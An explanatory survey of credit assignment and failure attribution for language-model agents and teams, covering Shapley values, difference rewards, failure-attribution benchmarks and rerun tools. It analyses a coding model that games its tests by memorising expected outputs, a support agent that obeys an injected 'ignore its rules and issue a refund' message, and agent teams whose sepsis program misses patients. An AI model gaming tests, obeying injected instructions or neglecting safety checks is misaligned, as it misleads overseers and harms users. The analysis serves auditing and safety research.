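In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task instead of a fixed set of examples. A grader gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the model's actions more or less likely depending on that reward. *Credit assignment* means deciding which actions, steps or agents a reward should strengthen or weaken. The reward is often a single number given at the end of a long attempt. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment in language models, reports that an answer to a hard competition problem can exceed 30,000 tokens, and that agents in one software-engineering setup averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. Popular training methods give every token in an attempt the same credit, so in a failed attempt, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of good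 actions after it.

### Credit for one agent's action

An agent's *policy* $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability that it takes action $a$ in situation $s$. Policy gradient methods, a standard family of training algorithms, move the model's parameters in the direction

$$\text{credit}\times\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s),$$

which makes the action more likely if the credit is positive and less likely if it is negative.

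Using the whole reward as credit works on average, but it is very noisy. Most methods use an estimate of the *advantage* instead:

$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

The advantage of an action is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the expected reward if the policy chooses as usual. If an agent normally succeeds 90% of the time from some point, but only 60% of the time after a certain tool call, the call has an advantage of −0.3. Advantage is a marginal measure because it reflects a change to one action, with the rest of the policy unchanged. The baseline is the agent's average behaviour.

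Subtracting $V(s)$ reduces the noise without changing the average update. For any number $b$ that doesn't depend on the action,

$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,b\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)=b\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=b\,\nabla 1=0.$$

### Difference rewards and COMA

In a team, one reward $G(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ depends on everybody's actions. Agent $i$'s *difference reward* is the team reward minus what it would have been if agent $i$ had taken a default action $c_i$, such as doing nothing:

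$$D_i=G(a_i,a_{-i})-G(c_i,a_{-i}),$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions. This is the leave-one-out effect, with the default action as the baseline. Suppose the agent switches from $a_i$ to $a_i'$ while the others do the same as before. The second term doesn't contain the agent's action, so it cancels:

$$D_i(a_i')-D_i(a_i)=G(a_i',a_{-i})-G(a_i,a_{-i}).$$

The agent can therefore improve its own difference reward only by improving the team's reward, and by exactly the same amount.

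Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, trace difference rewards to work by Wolpert and Tumer in 2001. In 2018 Foerster and colleagues introduced *COMA*, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, which replaces the fixed default with an average over the agent's own alternatives:

$$A_i=Q(s,a)-\sum_{a_i'}\pi_i(a_i'\mid h_i)\,Q\bigl(s,(a_i',a_{-i})\bigr).$$

Here $h_i$ is what agent $i$ has observed. With only one agent, the formula reduces to the ordinary advantage. COMA trains a second network, a *critic*, to estimate $Q$, which avoids replaying the situation with each alternative action. The sum requires listing every possible action, which is easy for a game character with a few moves but impossible for an agent that writes messages.

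### A team with two reviewers

Suppose a planner, a coder and two reviewers earn 12 points if there is a plan, some code and at least one review. On this run, all four did their jobs. Under their current policies, the planner does its job three-quarters of the time and the coder half the time.

| | Difference reward | COMA | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Coder | 12 | 6 | 5 |
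| First reviewer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second reviewer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 24 | 9 | 12 |

The default in the first and last columns is to do nothing. COMA gives the planner 12 minus the 9 that its policy would have earned on average, so the planner's credit shrinks as its policy makes good actions more likely. Only the Shapley values add up to the reward. They average over the 24 orders in which the agents can join, and a reviewer adds to the reward in only 2 of them, when the planner and coder have already joined and the other reviewer has not. Each reviewer therefore gets 1, and the planner and coder split the other 10.

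The reviewers are redundant, so both marginal methods give them no credit, and neither has an incentive to keep reviewing every time. If the reward subtracts half a point for each review's computing time, both learn to review less often. They won't both stop, because if one reviews with probability $q$, the other gains $12(1-q)-0.5$ on average by reviewing, which is positive once $q$ falls below about 96%. Training will probably end with one reviewer who always reviews and one who never does. This maximizes the reward as defined but leaves the team without a backup reviewer.

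Marginal credit can preserve a backup if training includes the failures that the backup guards against. Suppose each review independently fails 10% of the time. A second reviewer then raises the chance of success from 90% to 99%, which adds 1.08 points to the expected reward, more than the second review subtracts. An auditor of a team with duplicate safety checks should therefore ask how often the checks failed during training.

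Under Shapley credit, both reviewers keep working because each receives 1 point and reviewing uses only 0.5. But if planning uses 8 points, the planner's net Shapley credit is 5 − 8 = −3, so it learns to stop, and the team loses 12 points while saving only 8. With the difference reward, the planner's net is 12 − 8 = 4, so it correctly learns to continue. Parfit's rescuers made the same kind of mistake as the planner that stops when they chose by their share of the lives saved.

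### Dividing one reward among many steps

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, apply the Shapley formula to the actions in a single run. They rerun the episode with some of the actions replaced by draws from a baseline policy, normally the agent's current policy. While the rerun stays on the original path it reuses the original luck, and once it leaves the path it draws new luck. If $Y$ is the original reward and $Y'$ the reward with every action replaced, the credits $\phi_t$ satisfy

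$$\phi_1+\dots+\phi_T=Y-Y'.$$

Training then uses these credits in place of the original rewards. This is a form of *reward redistribution*, which turns one reward at the end into a signal at every step.

For example, suppose a lock needs two correct choices in a row, the agent gets each right half the time, and a wrong first choice ends the attempt. Opening the lock earns a reward of 1. After a successful attempt, redrawing either choice alone lowers the expected reward to 1/2, and redrawing both lowers it to 1/4. The two choices split the difference of 3/4 equally, so each gets 3/8. If the first choice was right and the second wrong, the attempt fails, but the first choice still gets a credit of 1/8, while the second gets −3/8.

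The paper states that these credits give the same average update as the original reward and therefore the same best policy. But the proof uses the sum of the credits, while training multiplies each step's gradient by that step's own credit. This difference affects the updates in the lock example. A correct first choice gets an average credit of 1/4, which equals its advantage. A correct second choice gets 3/8, but its advantage is 1/2, so its update is only three-quarters as strong as the advantage would make it. Its credit is lower because a redrawn first choice sometimes ends the attempt before the rerun reaches the second choice. More generally, if the baseline is the current policy, an action's average credit is its advantage multiplied by a positive factor that can vary from step to step. Each step's update therefore has the right direction on average, but the relative sizes of the updates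 change, which could matter when steps share parameters.

So this kind of Shapley credit is, on average, a rescaled marginal credit. It can also give redundant agents no credit. If both reviewers in the team always review, redrawing their actions from the current policy produces the same reviews, and both get zero. They get 1 each only when the baseline is doing nothing.

In one experiment, the agent took 100 steps with very noisy rewards, and only the first action affected the outcome. The new method found the right policy in 100% of runs. REINFORCE, which uses the whole reward as credit, succeeded in about 58%, and PPO, a popular method based on estimated advantages, in about 5%. Much of the improvement comes from reusing the same random outcomes when comparing actions. If a coin toss adds 0 or 100 points and the right action adds 1, the action's effect is hard to detect in the total, but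 rerunning with the same toss and a different action changes the total by exactly 1. A leave-one-out rerun would have the same benefit. Because only one action matters, there is also no credit to divide, so this result provides little evidence about Shapley values in particular.

A longer version of the lock, where every choice matters, is a better test of dividing credit. Only the new method kept learning beyond ten steps. It also needed to replay the most important stretches of past runs, and it used more simulation in total than the other methods, none of which reran episodes with changed actions. On a task without noise, several older methods did as well or better.

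Li and colleagues also show how much the credits depend on the baseline. In a small maze, an agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. Nearly every step gets similar credit when the baseline is random behaviour. If the baseline is instead a policy that walks straight towards the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost no credit, because that policy would have taken them anyway.

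### Credit in teams of language models

Language-model teams are easier to rerun than robots, though each rerun takes computation. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) train a pair of models to solve mathematics problems. A Thinker writes out some reasoning, then a Solver reads it and gives the answer. Their method, CCPO, credits the Thinker with the pair's reward minus the reward when the Solver answers alone. If the Solver would have been right anyway, the Thinker gets zero. The Solver's credit can't be calculated the same way, because without the Solver there would be no answer, so it gets a mixture of the two rewards.

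CCPO's Solver-only reward doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote, so subtracting it leaves the Thinker's average update unchanged, just as subtracting $V(s)$ would. A redundant Thinker's average update would therefore also be zero under a shared reward. CCPO can reduce the noise around that average, though its later rescaling of the credits may also affect the result.

With one training algorithm, CCPO beat a shared reward on the MATH500 test for all four models, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points (5 to 11 of the 500 problems). On a smaller competition test, one model improved from 25% to 35%, but another fell from 57.5% to 45%. With a second algorithm, CCPO lowered one model's MATH500 score from 87.0% to 84.4%. The evidence for CCPO is modest, because the results were mixed and it used more computation than the shared reward.

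In SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), a planner divides a question among workers that use search tools. Each worker's credit is the team's reward minus the reward with that worker masked out. SHARP is named after Shapley, but this credit is a leave-one-out effect, which the paper presents as an approximation to the Shapley value. The planner's credit is a scaled average of the workers' positive credits, so if every worker is redundant, the planner's credit is also zero. SHARP averaged 32.56 on four benchmarks, against 30.81 for the best competing method, which gave every agent the same reward. SHARP's total reward also includes the shared team reward and a reward for valid tool calls, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of individual credit.

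Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose true Shapley credit for teams of language models. For each subset of agents, they would replay the conversation up to the first turn of an agent outside the subset, then let the agents in the subset continue from there. The shares add up to the team's reward. The proposal is theoretical, with no experiments. Yang and colleagues expect an agent that duplicates another's work to earn almost nothing. Leave-one-out credit does give this result, but the Shapley value gives two agents half the reward each if either could do the whole job.

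*The Trace Is the State* objects to removing agents at all. When an agent is removed, the others receive an empty message, which they rarely or never see in normal operation. The drop in reward then includes their reaction to the blank, much like spoofing when researchers ablate part of a network. More reruns don't help, because they only measure the same unusual situation more precisely. Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting shift is the same for every message the agent might have sent at that point, so it doesn't affect which of the agent's messages looks best. But it can distort comparisons between agents, such as when someone is looking for the agent to blame for a failure.

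They measured the shift on 150 problems with a three-agent team. In the 52 cases where the first agent's choice of message most clearly mattered, the average shift was only +0.02 on a reward from 0 to 1. Individual shifts were larger, averaging 0.20 in absolute value, though some of that must be sampling noise. Whether the shift is an error also depends on what the auditor wants to know. If the auditor wants to know how the team would perform with the agent switched off, the reaction to its absence is part of the answer.

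C3 draws several alternative messages from the same agent, lets the rest of the team finish the task after each one, and compares the rewards. It resembles COMA, but it runs the sampled alternatives instead of using a critic to predict their results. With four runs per message, C3's ranking of the messages correlated at 0.69 with a ranking based on 16 fresh runs. A critic trained on the same kind of data reached 0.29, and two independent 16-run rankings correlated at 0.73 with each other.

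When each message was limited to 512 tokens, a two-agent team trained with C3 scored 82.8% on MATH500, compared with 74.5% for a team trained on a shared score. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the team scored 88.5% before training and 89.5% after training with C3. Much of the gain at 512 tokens therefore seems to come from learning to work within the short limit. Credit for early messages is also harder to measure in long chains. At the first message of a two-agent chain, rankings from two halves of the runs had a correlation of 0.64. In a ten-agent chain, the correlation was 0.01, mainly because the alternative first messages barely differed in value.

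These reruns require a record of everything that affects the outcome. Zhang proves that without one, even the sign of an action's credit can be impossible to determine. Suppose an agent picks one of two tools according to a setting that the log omits, and always succeeds. The first tool might work in every setting and the second only in the setting where the agent picked it, or the reverse. The logs would be identical, but choosing the first tool over the second would raise the average success rate by 1/2 in the first case and lower it by 1/2 in the other.

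### Whether learning needs shares

Training a neural network by gradient descent uses only marginal credit. A small change $\delta$ to the parameters $\theta$ changes the expected reward $J$ by approximately $\nabla J(\theta)\cdot\delta$. The gradient is enough to choose a small improvement, so training doesn't require knowing what share of the current reward each parameter accounts for.

As with input features, a parameter can have a positive share of the reward even though lowering it slightly would raise the reward. Similarly, a person needs blood to live but wouldn't necessarily benefit from having more.

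Abram Demski's essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes backpropagation, the standard way of calculating these derivatives, as a sound way to turn global feedback into local feedback. In the discussion, a reader suggested Shapley values as a related idea but described the difference reward, which rewards each contributor by how much worse the group's decision would be without it. Demski replied that a system learning as it goes can't rerun a decision without one of its parts, so it needs a model of what would have happened. He also expected Shapley values to work badly for training neural networks, though he couldn't say exactly why.

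One answer was that removing a part is too drastic. We could instead give each part an adjustable level of influence and reward it if raising that level slightly would improve the decision. This is gradient descent again, as participants in the same exchange acknowledged. A further worry was that rewarding parts according to the damage their removal would cause might encourage fragile systems in which everything depends on everything else. The two reviewers illustrate this, since each earns nothing because the team has a backup.

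Marginal credit seems to be enough for choosing the next small update, but learning from it can still be hard. A parameter gets no signal where the reward is flat, even if a large change would help, and estimates of the derivative can be very noisy. Methods that divide the reward among steps can help with the noise, as long as the divided credit still points in the same direction as the marginal credit.

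### Which part of the reward taught a bad habit

Developers often add several rewards together. SHARP, for example, uses a weighted sum of rewards for the right answer, the agent's own credit and valid tool calls. If a model trained on such a sum develops an unwanted behavior, an auditor will want to know which reward caused it.

Suppose a coding model learns to game its tests by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. Its reward is the sum of scores for passing tests, formatting and brevity. At some point in training, its honest and gaming answers score as follows.

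| | Honest answer | Gaming answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Formatting | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Brevity | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

The last column attributes two-thirds of the preference for gaming to the tests and one-third to brevity. An auditor can calculate these figures without retraining if the developer has logged each term separately for every attempt. They are a better guide than each term's share of the reward earned, which is the easiest figure to calculate. Those shares add up to the whole reward because the reward is a sum, and formatting supplies 1.0 of the gaming answer's 2.4 points, or 42%. But formatting contributed nothing to the preference for gaming, because honest answers earn the same amount from it and the advantage subtracts whatever the answers have in common.

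Retraining without a term measures its marginal effect, which here could make it seem that neither term is responsible. Without the test score, brevity still favours gaming by 0.2. Without the brevity score, the tests still favour it by 0.4. The model might learn to game its tests in both cases, because the two terms are redundant. Training with each term alone would show that either one is enough. If the reward also included a penalty of 0.5 for suspicious-looking code, gaming would score only 0.1 more than honest answers, and removing either term would make honest answers score higher. Both terms would then be necessary, and each removal test would make the removed term look fully responsible.

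Many methods, including SHARP, divide each advantage by the spread of rewards in a group of attempts, which makes removal tests harder to interpret. If half the attempts are gaming and half are honest, the scaled advantages are +1 and −1 whether the reward gap between them was 0.6 or 0.2. Removing the test score therefore also amplifies whatever preference for gaming remains in the reward.

Removing the test score could also leave a model that can't code well enough to game anything, just as filtering out data sometimes reduced a habit by damaging the training. Replacing the tests with ones that are harder to game, and checking that the model still learns to code, would be more informative. The difference column describes only one moment in training, and the term that first led the model to try gaming the tests may not be the one that later reinforced the gaming.

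Three reward terms have only eight possible combinations, counting the untrained model as the one with no reward. A developer who can train a small model on each of the other seven, ideally several times, would learn which removals stop the gaming and how to divide the increase in gaming among the terms.

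## Blame when a team of agents fails

An auditor investigating one failure by a team of agents wants to know which agent to fix. The auditor has only one log, sometimes more than a hundred steps long, whereas a training algorithm can average the credit it assigns over thousands of runs. Here the factors are the agents' actions in the logged run, and the output is 1 if the team failed and 0 if it succeeded.

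### Naming the agent and the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this problem called Who&When. It contains 184 logs in which a team of language models failed to answer a practical question. An algorithm assembled the teams behind 126 of the logs, which have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have between 5 and 130 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours naming the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

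The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the same agent and step by reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step, or repeatedly halving it. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for finding the step was right 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for random guessing.

Results have improved since then. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) used Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports results for FAMAS, a method that compares repeated runs of a task. The GPT-4o and Jev judges below were not given the correct answer to the team's question.

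| Exact step found | 126 short logs | 58 Magentic-One logs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Jev, whole log at once | 50.0% | 24.1% |
| BLADE | 54.0% | 31.0% |
| FAMAS | 23.8% | 41.4% |

Most of the progress seems to come from better models, since reading the whole log at once works far better with Jev than it did with GPT-4o. BLADE finds the right step in only nine more logs than that method. Other recent results are lower. *DeFA* (2026) reran the step-by-step method on all 184 logs and found the right step in 22% to 27% of them. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a simple rule that looks for error messages, repetition and drift from the task found 10 of the 58 right steps in the Magentic-One logs, the same number as a GPT-4o judge.

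Scores are much higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers injected one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier that found the injected step in 90.86% of the text logs. When they trained it on natural failures from another benchmark, it found the faulty step in only 27.06%. The natural logs were also over four times as long on average, and the classifier had far fewer of them to learn from, so injection does not account for the whole difference.

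Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined the two systems in Who&When Pro that record the agent's reasoning. A classifier that read each step's reasoning in isolation picked out 95% to 100% of the injected errors. In one system, the reasoning stopped after the injected error. Judges trained on that system's labels scored at least 99.7%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps. High scores on injected errors can therefore come from detecting traces of the injection, so an auditor choosing a tool should look at its score on natural failures.

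### What makes an error decisive

Who&When defines a *decisive error* by a counterfactual. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ failed, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the run with a correct action at step $t$. The error at step $t$ is decisive if

$$Z(\tau)=1\quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(t)})=0.$$

If several errors are decisive, the benchmark labels the earliest. The label is based on a leave-one-out effect with a correct action as the baseline, so it gives a marginal attribution. Because it identifies only one agent, readers can easily take it to mean that this agent accounts for the whole failure.

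Suppose a team has to calculate a city's population density. A researcher copies the wrong population, and an analyst later divides by the wrong area. Either mistake is enough to make the answer wrong. Under the definition, the steps before the correction stay the same and later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If this means that the analyst's mistake disappears too, the researcher's error is decisive. But then the first mistake in any run is decisive, even a harmless one, because correcting it also removes every later mistake. If the team instead carries on as it did before, correcting either mistake leaves the other in place. The answer is still wrong, so neither error is decisive even though the team failed.

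Suppose the researcher copies the wrong population and a checker approves it. Correcting either action would make the run succeed, so both errors are decisive, and the researcher gets the blame under the earliest-error rule. A checker's lapse always comes after the mistake it should have caught, so a developer who counts these labels over many runs will rarely see a checker blamed, even though improving one checker might prevent more failures than improving five researchers.

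The experts did not rerun anything, so their labels are judgments about what would have happened. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experts independently labeled every step of 289 failed runs. They disagreed about which steps caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases, partly because they had different ideas of a good run. In one example, an analyst who expects the team to start with a web search blames a different step from one who thinks starting with code is fine. A judge's answer may therefore be reasonable even if it doesn't match a single label.

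### Substituting a correct action or redrawing the agent's own

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the definition by rerunning failed teams. A language model with access to the right answer goes through the log from the beginning and proposes a small correction to each action, without revealing the whole solution. The team continues from the corrected step, and the first correction that leads to success marks the decisive error. The researchers also injected errors into successful runs, bringing the total to over 2,000 labelled failures. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on these labels, and its feedback improved the performance of existing teams by 4.8% to 14.2%.

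Searching from the beginning favours early steps for two reasons. A well-informed correction can make a run succeed even at a step where the agent did nothing wrong, for example by adding a useful hint to a plan. Reruns also vary by chance. If the team would succeed in 30% of reruns without any correction, a search that stops at the first success has a 66% chance of ending within three steps, even if those steps were irrelevant.

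Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, takes a different approach, which needs no correct action. The tool keeps everything before step $k$ as it was, asks the same model to make the decision at step $k$ again, and lets the agent continue to the end. After many such reruns it calculates

$$\text{effect}_k = 1-P(\text{failure}\mid\text{redraw step }k),$$

where 1 represents the actual run, which failed. Each effect comes with a confidence interval.

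In Shah's example, a customer-support agent receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. To see what the tool would measure, suppose the agent decides to refund in 40% of reruns and always issues the refund once it has decided.

| Step redrawn | Failures in reruns | Effect |
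|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 40% | 0.6 |
| Decide to refund | 40% | 0.6 |
| Issue the refund | 100% | 0 |
| Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

Looking up the order seems as much to blame as deciding to refund it, because redrawing the first step also redraws everything after it, including the decision that mattered. Any early step is therefore assigned the effect of a later one. To correct for this, Shah blames the *point of commitment*, the latest step whose confidence interval still excludes zero. Here that is the decision to refund, and redrawing the steps after it no longer prevents the failure.

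The rule selects the last step that could have avoided the failure, which may not be the step where the failure began. Suppose a final reviewer would catch the bad refund one time in twenty. If the auditor reran the process ten times from the review, there is about a 60% chance that every rerun would fail and the reviewer would look irrelevant. A thousand reruns would reveal the small effect and move the blame to the reviewer. The auditor should therefore look at the effect of every step, as well as which step the rule selects.

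Substituting and redrawing can give opposite results for an agent with a fixed habit. Redrawing tests whether the agent could easily have done otherwise. If the support agent always obeys instructions hidden in messages, redrawing its decision produces the same refund every time, and every step has a measured effect of zero. Substituting a refusal tests whether a better action would have helped, and here it would show that the agent's decision determined the outcome. Causal Agent Replay can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or swap the model. Removing the instruction from the customer's message would expose this agent's habit.

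### When two mistakes combine

An effect measured at one step can't show how two steps share a failure. Shah tests this with an artificial run that fails only if two steps both go wrong. The reported total effect of 0.91 implies that each step goes wrong with probability $q=0.3$ when redrawn. Redrawing both leaves a failure rate of $q^2=0.09$, so the total effect is $1-0.09=0.91$.

If we redraw one step and hold the other at its mistake, the failure rate is 0.3 and the effect is 0.7. The two effects add up to 1.4, which is more than the whole. For the Shapley shares, we start with both steps redrawn and restore the original mistakes one at a time. Restoring the first raises the failure rate from 0.09 to 0.3, and restoring the second raises it from 0.3 to 1. Each step's share is therefore

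$$\tfrac12(0.21+0.70)=0.455.$$

| | First step | Second step | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw one step, keep the other mistake | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| Redraw one step and everything after it | 0.91 | 0.70 | 1.61 |
| Exact Shapley shares | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.91 |

The tool estimated Shapley shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for the first two steps and nearly zero for an irrelevant third step, with a total of 0.909. The middle row shows what the tool's single-step test would measure, since redrawing the first step also redraws the second. The first two steps contribute equally, but the second is the point of commitment, and Who&When would name the first.

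If either mistake were enough for failure, redrawing both would leave a failure rate of 0.51. Redrawing one step while holding the other mistake fixed would have no effect, and the Shapley shares would be 0.245 each. Redrawing the first step and everything after it would lower the failure rate by 0.49, while redrawing the second would have no effect, so the point of commitment would be the first step. The step the rule names therefore depends on whether the mistakes are redundant or jointly necessary, but we can't tell which from the named step alone.

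### Whether a rerun starts from the same place

Shah validated the method only on two artificial models with known causes, and demonstrated it with simulated tools. Real tools are harder to replay, because actions such as sending a payment or deleting a file have effects outside the run. Even in a simulation, the restored run may not start from exactly the same state as the original.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested whether restoring a saved state reproduces the original run, using a scripted agent whose tools sometimes failed at random. They saved 24 intermediate states and restored each one several times. The restored copies always agreed with one another but differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when the failure rate was 20%. The saved files were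 identical, but they left out the position of the random number generator. Saving that position too removed every difference.

An auditor who compares only restored copies would miss this problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend continuing from the restored state without any changes and measuring how often the result matches the original. None of the rerun methods they reviewed, including Causal Agent Replay, reports this rate. In their own test, the scripted agent retried failed calls, and the differences did not affect the final grade. They did not measure whether a language model would behave differently.

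### Introducing an error and passing it on

Many agents in a failed run may repeat the same false statement. In an example from BLADE, a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and later agents carry this into the final answer. Correcting any of the later agents might also have fixed the final answer, so a counterfactual test alone does not distinguish the agent that introduced the error from those that passed it on.

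BLADE tries to make this distinction by examining handoffs. For each step, Jev estimates which earlier steps it relied on. It then checks up to two of these sources and judges whether the receiving agent used the information faithfully, introduced an error, or passed on or repaired an existing one. Jev then chooses the decisive step from the whole log with these findings attached. It can still choose any step, because an error at a handoff may have been harmless or corrected later.

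Across four groups of failures, knowing which steps relied on which gave mixed results alone. Adding the judgments about how agents used the information raised accuracy in finding the right step by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points. The judgments were much more informative about injected errors than about natural failures. In the Magentic-One runs in Who&When Pro, an action that BLADE flagged as introducing an error was the decisive step 59.5% of the time, compared with 9.8% for other actions. For the natural failures in Who&When, the figures were 11.9% and 5.2%.

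The distinction also depends on what each agent was supposed to do. An agent told to format a report can reasonably repeat a wrong number, but an agent told to verify that number can't. This is why Guo and colleagues include the task's requirements in the check. These judgments would be much less reliable if the log omitted each agent's instructions.

### Rules for sharing the blame

Some audits need to divide a team's shortfall among its members, perhaps because different companies supplied the agents. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares several rules for doing this. Let $J$ be the team's expected performance. The total to divide, $\Delta$, is the highest $J the team could achieve minus its actual $J$. For any group $S$, $\Delta_S$ is the most $J$ could increase if only the agents in $S$ changed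 their behaviour.

- *Marginal blame* gives agent $i$ the amount $\Delta_{\{i\}}$, the gain it could have produced alone. This resembles a difference reward, with the agent's best behaviour as the baseline.
- *Shapley blame* applies the usual formula with $v(S)=\Delta_S$.
- The *Banzhaf index* averages the same increases, $\Delta_{S\cup\{i\}}-\Delta_S$, but gives every group $S$ equal weight, $1/2^{n-1}$.
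- *Average participation*, their own rule, takes each group's possible gain, splits it equally among the members who matter to at least one group, and averages the results over all $2^n-1$ non-empty groups.

It can be proved that no rule for assigning blame satisfies all four of the following conditions. The first three are among those behind the Shapley value: the agents' shares of blame add up to the total (completeness), interchangeable agents get equal blame, and an agent that never makes a difference gets none. The fourth is that an agent never gets more blame for switching to behaviour that improves the team's performance, or leaves it unchanged, while the other agents behave as before.

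Shapley blame fails the fourth condition, as the following example shows. A coder can be careful or sloppy, and a reviewer can be thorough or quick. The team's performance is as follows.

| | Thorough reviewer | Quick reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Careful coder | 6 | 10 |
| Sloppy coder | 4 | 3 |

The coder is in fact sloppy, so the reviewer should be thorough. With two agents, the reviewer's Shapley blame is

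$$\tfrac12\,\Delta_{\{\text{reviewer}\}}+\tfrac12\,\bigl(\Delta-\Delta_{\{\text{coder}\}}\bigr).$$

A thorough reviewer's blame is half of 0 plus half of 6 − 2, or 2. A quick reviewer's blame is half of 1 plus half of 7 − 7, or 0.5. The quick reviewer gets less blame even though reviewing quickly makes the team worse, because half of the blame depends on how well the reviewer would have worked with a careful coder.

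| Blame for the reviewer | Thorough | Quick |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley | 2 | 0.5 |
| Average participation | 1 | 1.5 |

Marginal blame always favours the thorough reviewer. Average participation does too, but this is guaranteed only if the change in behaviour doesn't alter which agents matter.

The drawback of average participation is that it leaves some blame unassigned. Triantafyllou and colleagues illustrate this with four agents who all choose the wrong action in a task that succeeds if at least $m$ of them choose the right one. The table gives the total blame under each rule as a multiple of the shortfall.

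| Agents who must change, $m$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Average participation | 1 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

When $m=1$, any agent could have saved the team alone, so marginal blame counts the shortfall four times. When two or more must change, it blames nobody. The Banzhaf index assigns more blame than there is shortfall when $m$ is 2 or 3. Average participation never does this, but when all four must change it assigns only a fifteenth of the shortfall. An auditor who saw such small scores might think the agents had done little wrong. (The Chockler–Halpern degree of responsibility would be $1/m$ for each agent.)

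Applying any of these rules requires knowing how the agents behave and how well groups of them could have done. An auditor must usually estimate the agents' behaviour from logs. In experiments, the researchers found that treating these estimates as exact typically gave some agent too much Shapley blame. They suggest giving each agent the lowest blame consistent with the evidence, which leaves still more of the shortfall unassigned. Working out how well a group could have done is manageable in their small simulations, but nobody can calculate the best possible behaviour of a group of language models writing free text. An auditor would have to choose a more modest baseline, such as a team that follows its instructions.

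### Failures that belong to no single agent

Methods that test only the agents' actions will blame an agent even when something else went wrong. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) describes a payment agent that closes a case because the system still shows the payment as pending. The payment has gone through, but the confirmation message was lost, so the customer never receives the goods they paid for.

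Sharma simulated 545 such losses with known causes, using fixed procedures instead of language models so that every rerun was exact. One method could change only the agent's actions, so it could not identify a lost message as the cause and attributed every loss caused by the message system to the agent. Correcting the actions it identified recovered none of the money.

In the 70 cases where either of two faults alone would have caused the loss, repairing one message at a time never found the cause. Searching for the smallest set of messages whose joint repair removed the loss found the cause in all 70, and so did Shapley values. The search is more useful for preventing another loss because it identifies which messages to repair together. It was also manageable, since no set contained more than two messages.

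The way a team divides its work can also cause a failure. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000, but it could not do both. In the team version, a manager split the work among eight coders, all running on the same model.

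Programs built by teams generally caught fewer cases than programs built by a single agent. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Testing a model alone is therefore a poor guide to how safely a team of copies will act.

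Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. The coders tended to stay within their assigned modules. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem once they noticed. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much of the safety difference remained after accounting for these three behaviours.

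| Compared with the ordinary team | Gain in share of cases caught | Gain left after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.241 | 0.039 |
| Team with a safety lead | 0.264 | 0.064 |
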